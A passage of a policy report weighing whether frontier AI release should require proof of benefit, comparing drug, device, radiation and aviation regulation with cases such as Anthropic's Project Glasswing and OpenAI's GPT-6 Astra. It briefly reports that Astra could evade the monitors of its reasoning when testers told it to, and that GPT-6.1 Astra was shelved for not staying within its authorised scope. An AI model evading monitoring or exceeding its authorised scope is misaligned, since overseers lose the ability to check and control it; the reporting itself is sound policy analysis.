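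Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source software. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message that quoted the count at the time.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
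| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been repaired doubled in just over five months, but the backlog tripled. Not all of the backlog is dangerous. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some will be false alarms, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. The count also covers all Claude models, so Mythos Preview accounts for only part of it.

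In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, found that about five months into the project Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repairs while its itemised ledger listed 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, but the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Garrity still considers AI tools extremely useful for finding flaws. The benefit therefore seems real but smaller than Anthropic's headline numbers imply.

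Even so, this is much better evidence than the discounts and user counts in Anthropic's first Risk Report, because other people can confirm that a flaw has been repaired. Some of these flaws would have been found anyway, by people or with models already on sale, and the evidence lacks a comparison that would show how many. The nearest thing to one comes from the browser maker Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while trying out Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The two versions contained different code, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain by those factors alone.

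Business customers also used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explained that these companies were mostly fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers to fix it. The benefit of a model therefore depends heavily on whether its user can repair the flaws it finds.

### GPT-6 Astra and its restricted functions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but restricted what most people could do with it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, which it had never given to one of its models before.

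OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged that its safeguards now "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the framework's condition for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In one set of tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At launch, OpenAI also acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers told it to try.

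Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work, got GPT-6 Astra first and that paying customers would follow within days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the general version helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws but blocks more advanced work. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

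Daybreak has two levels. Approved defenders can use the lower one, Blue, for tasks such as analysing malicious software. The higher one, Red, is for businesses that test the defences of systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI planned to extend Astra's less restricted form to Blue after an initial group had tested it, but the rules on the programme's help page still reserve it for Red. Applicants must show who they are and what they will use the model for. OpenAI also considers their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a test of benefit to people other than the applicant. Buying a contract does not guarantee access.

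The difference between access levels can be large. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model that preceded Astra, answered 95% of requests for advanced security work. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% for the public and 2% for Blue members, so Blue approval gave members almost no extra help with that work.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

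OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving that release, and Reuters relayed the reason, which was that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. As reported, OpenAI based the decision on risk alone.

Vetting users would have helped less with GPT-6.1 Astra, because it keeps out people who mean harm, and a model can exceed its instructions even when it works for an honest user such as a hospital. That may be why OpenAI held the model back instead of giving it to a smaller group. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, so the delay denied them only the improvement between the two versions. OpenAI's list of models for Daybreak now includes GPT-6.2 Astra but not GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that the company skipped that version and released a later one.

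### One model, several balances of benefit and risk

Choosing who can use a model changes both its benefit and its risk. Suppose a model has the following values for three groups of users, and the risk limit T is 10, as in the earlier example.

| Users | Benefit | Risk | Benefit minus risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of critical software | 60 | 4 | 56 |
| Other companies | 25 | 8 | 17 |
| Everyone else | 15 | 68 | −53 |
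| All three | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Under the weighing rule, a developer that compares only a general release with no release will approve the general release, because 100 is more than 80. But releasing the model only to the first two groups would produce a net benefit of 73 instead of 20. A benefit case for the model as a whole can therefore support the wrong release, even if every figure in it is correct.

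With a fixed limit, by contrast, the risk-only and two-condition rules both reject a general release and allow one to the maintainers. They also exclude the other companies, because adding them would raise the total risk to 12, even though those companies would gain more than they put at risk. The exception rule permits all three releases.

Maintainers get a head start because their repairs make such models less dangerous by the time other people get access or a competitor releases something similar. If repairs reduced the risk posed by everyone else from 68 to 12, that group's balance would become slightly positive. For this to work, repairs must outpace the spread of such models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, while most of the open-source flaws it has reported are still not known to be repaired.

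### Which rules the companies followed

Anthropic's choice of Glasswing members in June resembles the two-condition rule, applied to users instead of products. New members had to meet security requirements, and their software had to matter to a great many people. Under a risk-only rule, a games studio with excellent security would have qualified as easily as a water company. But Anthropic has never said how much cyber risk it would accept from a member, so the weighing rule could have produced the same list.

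Another, less demanding explanation is that Anthropic could admit only so many organisations at once, so it started with those that could do the most good. It expects that hundreds of thousands will eventually need access to the most advanced tools, and it wants to offer such models to everyone once it has adequate safeguards. The games studio would then get access later without having to show any greater benefit. On this explanation, Anthropic used benefit to decide who got access first and risk to decide when to open access to everyone.

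OpenAI followed its framework's risk-only rule for the general version of Astra. For the restricted functions, it considers an applicant's likely contribution alongside trust, risk and intended use, with no minimum for any of them, an approach closest to the weighing rule.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with both the risk-only rule and the two-condition rule, so it is not evidence of what OpenAI would do with a safe model that does very little good, such as product X.

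### Who chooses, and who can check

These arrangements let a private company decide who gets better protection from hackers. A bank in Glasswing can search its systems for security flaws with a tool that a rival bank cannot buy. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services, so Anthropic had commercial ties to some of the organisations it picked. The restriction is also hard to reconcile with its rationale, because if defenders need the model because attackers will soon have something similar, every legitimate defender left out is in more danger.

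The companies have a partial answer. When a partner repairs a widely used operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits, including the rival bank. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) also describes $1 billion in subsidised access and support for defenders, with priority for organisations that have few resources. But OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that expressing interest guarantees neither funding nor access, so OpenAI still chooses who receives them.

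Anthropic has suggested that an independent body involving both companies and governments might eventually run projects of this kind. That would reduce the conflict of interest, but the body would need to publish its criteria. The White House was independent of Anthropic when it objected to the April expansion, but the public learned its reasons only from anonymous officials.

Outsiders also cannot easily check the benefit. Most of the 10,000 flaws from Glasswing's first weeks were in partners' own software, where nobody outside can examine them. OpenAI does not explain in its Daybreak rules how it measures an applicant's ability to strengthen wider security. Anthropic has a good reason for some of the secrecy, since describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. For open-source software, it publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding, which readers can compare with the details once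 Anthropic releases them. This comparison would reveal later changes to the record, but it does not show whether the finding mattered.

Anthropic could publish totals without telling an attacker where to find individual flaws. These could include how many flaws its partners have repaired, how many the partners judged to be serious, and how many an older model also finds.

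## What the cases share, and where the comparison with medicine fails

Rules that require proof of benefit are common in medicine and rare in AI. In the table, "nobody" means the rule does not require anyone to argue for benefit, though a company may still do so.

| Case | Rule | Who argues for the benefit | Who judges it | Evidence of benefit | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical devices | Two-condition | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, and a notified body for many devices | Clinical data | Mainly patients |
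| EU cosmetic lenses, fillers and similar products | Risk-only | Nobody | Nobody | Proof of performance only | Mainly users |
| US high-risk devices | Weighing, plus proof of effect | Manufacturer | FDA | Clinical data | Mainly patients |
| US devices cleared under 510(k) | No worse than an older device | Nobody directly | FDA judges only equivalence | Comparison with the older device | Mainly patients |
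| New drugs in the US and EU | Weighing, plus proof of effect | Company | Regulator | Controlled trials | Mainly patients |
| Drugs in Norway until 1994 | Need test on top of the usual ones | Company | Regulator | Comparison with drugs already on sale | Mainly patients |
| New uses of radiation | Two-condition (weighing for patients) | Applicant, often an industry body | Government | Written case on health, economy and environment | Workers, neighbours, later generations |
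| High-risk AI in the EU | Risk-only | Nobody | Nobody | None | People whose cases the system assesses |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Risk-only | Nobody | Nobody | None | The public |
| US agencies' own AI | Benefit documented, no pass mark | Agency | Agency | Metrics or a qualitative analysis | People affected by its decisions |
| NIST's voluntary framework | Benefit documented, no fixed limit | The organisation | The organisation | Its own description | People affected by the system |
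| California's SB 53 | Developer's own published limit | Nobody | Nobody | None | The public |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Benefit explained, no duty to refuse | Anthropic | Its executives | Its account of its own work | The public |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks | Risk-only | Nobody | Nobody | None | The public |
| Meta's framework | Residual risk and unspecified factors | Not stated | Meta | Not stated | The public |
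| Access to Mythos Preview | Close to two-condition, by user | Anthropic | Anthropic | How many people depend on the user's software | Possible victims of cyberattacks |
| Access to Astra's restricted functions | Close to weighing, by user | Applicant | OpenAI | Intended use and likely contribution to security | Possible victims of cyberattacks |

The drug company, reactor industry or AI developer that wants to go ahead usually writes the case for benefit itself. Who judges that case varies much more. FDA reviewers can refuse a drug and have no share in its sales. At Anthropic, the chief executive who approves the Risk Report also runs the business.

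Nearly every case that counts benefit counts it for a specific use. The FDA looks at one drug for one condition, a British minister at one class of practice, and a federal agency at one task. Even in Project Glasswing, Anthropic considered what a particular organisation's software does for other people. The main exception is Anthropic's Risk Report, which claims benefits for the whole company, and its evidence is among the weakest in the table.

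Whether the law requires proof of benefit probably depends more on how easily people can measure the benefit than on any principle about who deserves protection. Who bears the risk does not explain the requirement. Radiation and frontier AI can both harm people who never chose the product, yet radiation law requires a benefit case for even the smallest dose, while most AI rules never require one. Medical regulators require the strongest evidence of benefit, although patients can usually refuse treatment.

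People who propose an "FDA for AI" are mostly thinking of the FDA's power to block dangerous products. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Approval regulation relies on conditions that medicine largely meets, such as a clearly defined product, known types of harm and tests that outsiders can observe. They think frontier AI does not yet meet several of these conditions, but might later. Their doubts are mainly about measuring risk, but most also apply to measuring benefit.

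### Intended use and off-label use

The FDA judges a drug under the conditions of use on its label, but a general-purpose model has no such label. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) contrasts medical software, which its maker intends for stated medical purposes, with models that can do many tasks and serve as the base for other products. The institute's *Safety first?* argues that tests of a model such as GPT-4 reveal very little about the safety of an app built on it. Such tests also reveal very little about the app's benefit, because a good model inside a badly designed app may help nobody.

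For this reason, the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that FDA's approach fits finished applications best. The agency had already approved more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for approval regulation of frontier models. Most of these devices came through 510(k) clearance, so not all of them had to show a benefit directly. Still, a program that looks for strokes on brain scans has a defined group of patients and a result that doctors can check.

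A benefit case does not have to cover every use of a model. Suppose the harm from all of a model's uses totals 8, and its developer can document benefits of 6 from programming, 3 from translation and 2 from summarising medical notes. These benefits total 11, which exceeds the harm, and any other uses can only add to the benefit because the 8 already includes their harms. A safety case cannot leave uses out in this way, because an omitted use could cause deaths. The lack of an intended use is therefore a bigger obstacle to estimating R than to estimating B.

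Drugs also have unapproved uses. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug "off label", for a condition or patient that the label doesn't cover. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* that 21% of the use of common drugs was off label, and that 73% of this had little or no scientific support. Drug regulators have thus for decades tolerated uses that go well beyond the evidence, and a regulator of AI could also approve a model based on its main uses.

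Off-label prescribing is an imperfect comparison because a doctor has to write the prescription and an insurer may decline to pay for it. The AI Now Institute describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence when the FDA's review has not been rigorous enough. When someone asks a chatbot about chest pain, there is usually no such check by a doctor or an insurer.

### Agreed measures of success

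The natalizumab trial tracked relapses and disability, which neurologists already accepted as measures of multiple sclerosis. Frontier models have no similarly accepted measure. AI Now Institute finds no consensus on what counts as efficacy in AI, and warns against measuring it mainly by profit or growth. Even on risk, where researchers have done far more work, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found that experts generally wanted developers to justify their thresholds but did not agree on how.

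A convenient measure can also be the wrong one. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites medical software that estimated patients' needs from the health system's past spending on them. Spending was a poor guide to need, and the software systematically misjudged the needs of Black patients. It could have predicted spending perfectly and still directed care to the wrong people.

But medicine did not start with agreed measures. The AI Now Institute relays an argument by Amy Kapczynski, a member of its advisory council, that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, a duty to show benefit would lead to better ways of measuring it. That is a good reason not to wait for perfect measures, but the process can be slow. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulation took most of a century to develop.

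AI benchmarks are used much like the early signs that the FDA relies on for accelerated approval. A model's score on programming problems is available within days, while its effect on the software people use may take years to appear. These early measures are useful if someone later checks the real outcome, but companies often don't. According to a study that Carpenter and Ezell cite, makers of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research five years after approval.

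### Risks to people who never use the product

A patient who takes a pill usually gets both its benefit and its side effects, and can decline it. The buyer of an AI system and the person at risk from it are often different people, as with hiring software. AI Now Institute distinguishes a system's users, who acquire it, from its subjects, the people they use it on, and notes that users often have much more power.

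MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 270 experts, reports that those most vulnerable to AI risks are not those most responsible for addressing them. The gap is widest in a catastrophe, when someone who dies in an epidemic of an engineered virus may never have heard of the model that helped create it.

A benefit case is still possible when outsiders bear some of the risk. The FDA counts harm to non-patients when it reviews opioids and vaccines, and nuclear regulators routinely consider people who live near a reactor. Outsiders can also benefit, as they do when a Glasswing partner repairs software that millions of people run. But nobody has asked the outsiders, so someone else has to decide how much risk to them a user's gain justifies. A company that sells the model has a poor claim to make that decision.

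### Withdrawing a product

The FDA can request a recall of a dangerous drug, although it is less effective at removing drugs from the market than at keeping them off it. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model, cannot get the copies back. Carpenter and Ezell also observe that a drug that fails in testing can sit on a shelf with little danger of theft, whereas a thief could copy an unreleased model and use it. A model can therefore pose a risk before the public benefits from it.

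Models that run only on the developer's computers, however, are easier to withdraw than drugs. After a drug recall, some pills remain in people's homes, but a company can cut off everyone's access to a hosted model at once. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described how Claude Fable had returned after weeks offline with new safeguards that limited what it could do. It complained that nobody knew what had made the model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough. That is a fair objection to how the government ran the process, but the episode also shows that a hosted model can be withdrawn effectively.

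For a hosted model, an approver could accept modest evidence of benefit at first and require the developer to withdraw the model if better evidence did not follow within six months. This would not work for published weights, because the developer could not withdraw them. Before release, the approver would have to weigh all the good and harm the model might ever do, including harm from people who later remove its safeguards.

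### Harms that come one at a time and harms that come together

Drug harms are mostly independent (liver damage in one patient does not make it more likely in the next), so each patient in a trial adds information. If none of n patients suffers a given harm, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its probability is below roughly 3/n. Showing that a drug kills fewer than one patient in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 patients, which is impractical before approval but possible afterwards.

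Suppose a million people take a drug with a one-in-100,000 risk of death. The expected number of deaths is 10, and the actual number will nearly always be between 4 and 17. Now suppose an AI model has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a single disaster that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is again 10, but the actual number will almost certainly be zero and will otherwise be a million. A billion safe conversations with the model do not count as a billion independent trials, because one newly discovered way around its safeguards could raise the danger in all later conversations.

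Carpenter and Ezell think perhaps the greatest obstacle to FDA-style approval is that AI testing does not match well with the "large samples and well-defined risks" of medicine. Testers can also fail to imagine some scenarios. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests on institutions exposed to the housing market, but none of the tests included a severe enough fall in house prices.

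Some vaccines and other biological products can cause infections that spread from person to person, so harms in medicine are not always independent, though specialists know many of the warning signs. A better comparison is aviation, where Koessler and colleagues cite a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Nobody could confirm that an aircraft meets this limit by waiting for crashes, so engineers calculate its failure rate from those of individual parts. AI researchers can try the same approach by estimating separately how many groups want to build a biological weapon, how much a model would help them and how likely they would then be to succeed. However, they can't test a terrorist group the way an engineer can measure a fuel pump's failure rate by running it until it breaks.

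### Short product lives and comparison with earlier models

A drug may stay on sale for decades, so a two-year trial is reasonable. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded GPT-5.6 Sol within months, so a trial that started when a model came out would often report on a product most customers had stopped using. Models also change while on sale. Carpenter and Ezell note that later training, or software that connects a model to other tools, can alter its risks enough to raise the question of whether it is still the same product.

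The flu vaccine is a partial precedent for carrying evidence of benefit from one model to the next. Manufacturers change its strains regularly, and the FDA does not demand a new effectiveness trial for each change. Anthropic similarly suggests that each risk analysis it recommends for the whole industry could cover a broad category of models instead of a single release. If an earlier model has a well-measured benefit and its successor does the same work at least as well, the earlier evidence can support the successor's case for benefit. Evidence about risk is harder to carry over, since a more capable model may do harm that its predecessor could not.

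American regulators can clear a new medical device by comparing it with one already cleared. This is the part of medical regulation closest to AI developers' arguments from marginal risk. Both depend on somebody having examined the starting point, and both can go wrong when the comparison is repeated. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes "predicate creep", in which successive generations of devices drift away from the use that regulators originally approved.

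If the risk limit is 10, a first model might have a risk of 4 and each successor might add 2. The fourth successor would then exceed the limit with a risk of 12, even though no model was much riskier than the one before. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline prevents this, because the comparison includes the risk added by earlier models. In its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon, Anthropic gives an example of such a baseline, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

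### What studies have measured so far

The largest study of AI's effect on software is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). The researchers followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, partly because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. They also checked that the two groups had similar trends in activity before adoption.

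Autocomplete alone raised developers' commits, which are saved sets of changes to code, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%. Developers who adopted every generation of tool, including agents that work alone, made 180% more commits, worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases, meaning finished versions for others to use.

The gap between code and releases has a plausible cause. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it and decide what to ship. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version of their model, with U for AI-written code and H for human effort, both starting at 1 and counting equally, output is

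Y = (½U⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If H stays at 1 and U grows without limit, Y approaches 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Infinite code would raise output by only 26%.

Software releases benefit people only if someone uses them. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. A growing share of the new apps attracted almost no audience. These apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The study could not measure quality directly, and it does not cover software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of the gain.

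In a smaller study with a stronger design, Becker and colleagues (2025) at METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers had to do on their own open-source projects. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust benefit cases that rely on satisfied users. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, many programmers avoided tasks that they might have to do without AI. Benefit therefore becomes harder to measure as people come to depend on the tools, because fewer of them will agree to work without AI.

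In medicine, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that used one of OpenAI's models to warn clinicians of possible mistakes (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The study covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, some with the assistant and some without. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. Patients did not report significantly better recoveries, but most would have recovered anyway, so an improvement would have been hard to detect. OpenAI helped run the study, and an independent replication would be more persuasive.

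Bean and colleagues (2026) tested how well chatbots help people assess medical problems without a clinician (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and assigned them to use either a chatbot or their usual sources. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Many gave the chatbot incomplete information or missed the right suggestion among several. A developer that submitted only the models' own score as evidence of benefit would have greatly overstated the benefit to users.

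In education, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey one of two versions of GPT-4, or neither, during maths practice (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*). An ordinary chat version raised practice scores by 48%, and a tutoring version that gave hints raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the chat version scored 17% lower than the control group, who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as the control group. Both versions used the same model, so whether it harmed learning depended on the instructions the researchers gave it.

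None of these results shows how much one frontier model adds. Most compare AI with no AI, and Demirer and colleagues pool tools from several companies. Suppose developers produce 100 units of software without AI, 128 with last year's model and 130 with the new one. AI then adds 30 units in total, but only 2 of them come from releasing the new model. The number of people a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference it has to detect, so detecting the 2-unit gain takes about (30/2)² = 225 times as many people as detecting the 30-unit gain.

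AI companies are unusually well placed to run such a study. They have millions of customers and could randomly give some the old model and others the new one. No drug company could run a randomized trial so cheaply. AI companies would quickly learn whether the new model helps people finish tasks sooner, but they would learn much less about whether the software found users or the patient recovered, because those things happen after the customer's session ends.

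### The Oxford discussion of benefits

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss a standard for risk tiers, which are bands of expected harm, each with its own safeguards. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard should take account of the benefits lost when a developer holds a system back. The developer would first place a system in a tier, then ask whether its benefits outweigh the need for safeguards or justify releasing it despite a high risk. This is the exception rule, which was meant for valuable but dangerous systems like product Y. The paper does not discuss refusing a safe system that does little good.

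They found benefits even harder to estimate than risks. Productivity gains are spread thinly across the economy, and it is hard to tell how much any one system contributed. AI will probably contribute to medical breakthroughs, but nobody can predict how likely a given model is to help cure cancer. Some benefits are also hard to compare with deaths. Higher GDP probably lengthens lives in most cases, but there is no obvious way to decide how much extra GDP would offset the deaths from a terrorist attack, and relief from loneliness is even harder to compare with deaths.

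Caputo and colleagues therefore recommend that the standard focus on harm until people can measure harms and benefits well enough to compare them. AI Now Institute draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same lack of evidence. It wants regulators to make developers explain what problem a system addresses and what good it does, because otherwise nobody will produce the evidence. They disagree partly about who should have to act while the evidence is missing.

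### A calculation with an uncertain catastrophe

Suppose everyone agrees to count only lives, which removes the problem of comparing GDP with deaths. If a model has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, the expected loss is 10 lives. If the model would also save 50 lives through better medical care, it appears well worth releasing.

But the probability is a guess. Suppose informed people's estimates range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, and their estimates of the benefit range from 5 to 500 lives saved. These figures are invented to illustrate wide ranges. The table gives lives saved minus expected deaths.

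| Chance of disaster | Expected deaths | Balance if the model saves 5 | Balance if it saves 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | +4.9 | +499.9 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | +4 | +499 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | −5 | +490 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | −95 | +400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | −995 | −500 |

The balance ranges from a loss of 995 lives to a gain of almost 500. The model is a net gain even at the lowest benefit if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 200,000, and a net loss even at the highest benefit if the chance is above 1 in 2,000. Between those two figures, the result depends on the benefit.

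Averaging the estimates doesn't settle whether the benefit outweighs the expected loss. Suppose someone treats every factor of ten in each range as equally likely, and the two ranges as unrelated. The middle estimates are then 50 lives saved and 10 lost, and the chance that the benefit is larger than the expected loss is about two in three. But the average benefit is 107 lives and the average loss is 109, because the few worst estimates dominate the average loss. Both summaries are reasonable and rest on the same beliefs, but the middle estimates favour release while the averages are very slightly against it. Anyone who thinks a million deaths at once is worse than a million separate deaths would lean further against release.

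Narrowing the estimate of risk would help more than better evidence of benefit. Even if a perfect trial showed that the model saves exactly 50 lives, the balance would still run from −950 to +49.9. But if a safety case showed convincingly that the chance of disaster is at most 1 in a million, the expected loss would be at most one life, which is less than even the lowest estimate of 5 lives saved. If the limit were 1 in 100,000, a model at the limit would have to save more than 10 lives, and a model that saved nobody would fail under either limit.

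## Arguments for and against a separate benefit requirement for frontier AI

An aircraft maker has to convince American regulators that a new plane is safe to fly, but not that airlines need it. A drug company has to show that a new drug is both safe and effective. People who want governments to require approval for frontier AI models often cite both industries, but most of the leading proposals of 2026 follow the aircraft approach and don't require a separate case for benefit.

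### What the 2026 proposals would make developers prove

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June, according to Turan (2026). He proposes that qualified third parties test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would test for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, so an official couldn't refuse a model for doing too little good. Unlike Anthropic's own policy, this risk-only rule doesn't address benefit.

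Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a different plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would create a standards body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. He announced the plan in July and hoped to see it working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis hopes that AI will bring new drugs and clean energy, but he doesn't make any benefit a condition of release.

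Neither Amodei's plan nor Hassabis's makes anyone responsible for judging benefit. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts the two plans on who should have final authority. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases from its first day, while Hassabis prefers an industry-funded body overseen by the government.

The position of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is less clear. In an October 2026 podcast, he said that AI companies should have to prove to a federal regulator that their products are safe, as Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports. He compared this to the roughly $1 billion of work it takes to convince the FDA about a new drug. A month later, he seemed to want companies to make a case for benefit too. Libnanews' *AI* describes an interview in the British press in which he proposed an international authority, to which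 companies would submit evidence comparing a model's expected benefits with its possible harms. This account is second-hand, however, and leaves unclear whether he would refuse a safe model with little benefit.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has called for a benefit test since 2023. *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023) recommends an FDA-like system for large-scale deployments, "balancing risks and benefits". In an article from the same period, he called for an approval process "showing that the benefits outweigh the risks". GeekWire reports that he asked a Seattle audience in 2024 whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Taken literally, his proposal is the weighing rule, since he names no fixed limit.

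But Marcus told the Senate that companies should submit a safety case, which need not mention benefits. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* (July 2026), he also called the FINRA model excellent, although Hassabis's plan has no benefit test. He seems willing to accept a safety test as a first step.

The strictest demand comes from *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Writing for themselves and not the whole institute, they argue that a developer should estimate the total risk its approach poses to society, and halt if that risk exceeds the expected benefit. They found no published calculation by Anthropic that weighed the risk it causes against the risk its research removes. Anthropic's later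 Risk Reports make a comparison, but without such numbers.

Collman and colleagues suspect that an honest estimate would show the risk to be unacceptable, whether or not the benefits are counted. They therefore worry mainly about work with a very large risk, like product Y, and want to stop companies from justifying it with vague promises. Product X, whose small risk exceeds an even smaller benefit, would also fail their test.

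### Research on FDA-style approval

Much of the research on approval for AI, including Carpenter and Ezell's, focuses on risk. *Certified Safe* acknowledges in a footnote that drug companies must also prove efficacy, but bases its plan on aircraft certification.

Under that plan, a developer would need permission before training a very large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for deployment, and the developer would design an experiment to test each one. The regulator would check the results and issue a document stating how the developer could deploy the model. The developer could complete every step without describing the model's benefits.

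The Ada Lovelace Institute wants two approval gates. The first would apply to the model, because that is where risks can most obviously spread. At the second, existing sector agencies would review high-risk uses. Developers would carry the burden of proof at the first gate, as drug companies do with the FDA.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* goes furthest towards a benefit requirement. It argues that AI will always have potential harms, so regulators have to ask whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and should assess safety and efficacy together. It concedes that clear evidence of the benefits is lacking, partly because makers of general-purpose AI seldom make specific, testable claims.

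### Consent and doubt about the risk

One argument for requiring developers to justify a risk that is already within the limit is that the people at risk never agreed to it. *Certified Safe* points out that large-scale AI risks fall on whole populations, while developers and users get most of the rewards. If a company exposes a stranger to a small chance of death, she can reasonably ask what the risk is for, and telling her that the chance is below a limit the company chose doesn't answer her question.

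Yet people routinely impose small risks on one another without having to justify them. Drivers must have a licence and a roadworthy car and keep to the speed limit, but they don't have to show pedestrians that a trip is worthwhile. Pedestrians accept the risk partly because many of them drive too and partly because an elected government made the rules. A public risk limit for AI could work similarly, with people accepting the limit through their representatives instead of accepting each model.

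That is a good defence of a limit set openly by a public body, but not of one that a developer sets for itself. It is also weaker for people who would share the danger of an engineered virus but never use AI. A benefit test wouldn't fully resolve their objection either, because it compares total benefit with total risk, and they may get none of the benefit. The argument from consent therefore still holds, but it supports a public limit at least as strongly as it supports requiring a case for benefit.

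Doubt about the risk itself gives a better reason to ask about benefit. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. A model passes its tests, and the approver is 95% sure that the true chance is 1 in 100,000. The remaining 5% is for the possibility that the testers missed something and the chance is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then

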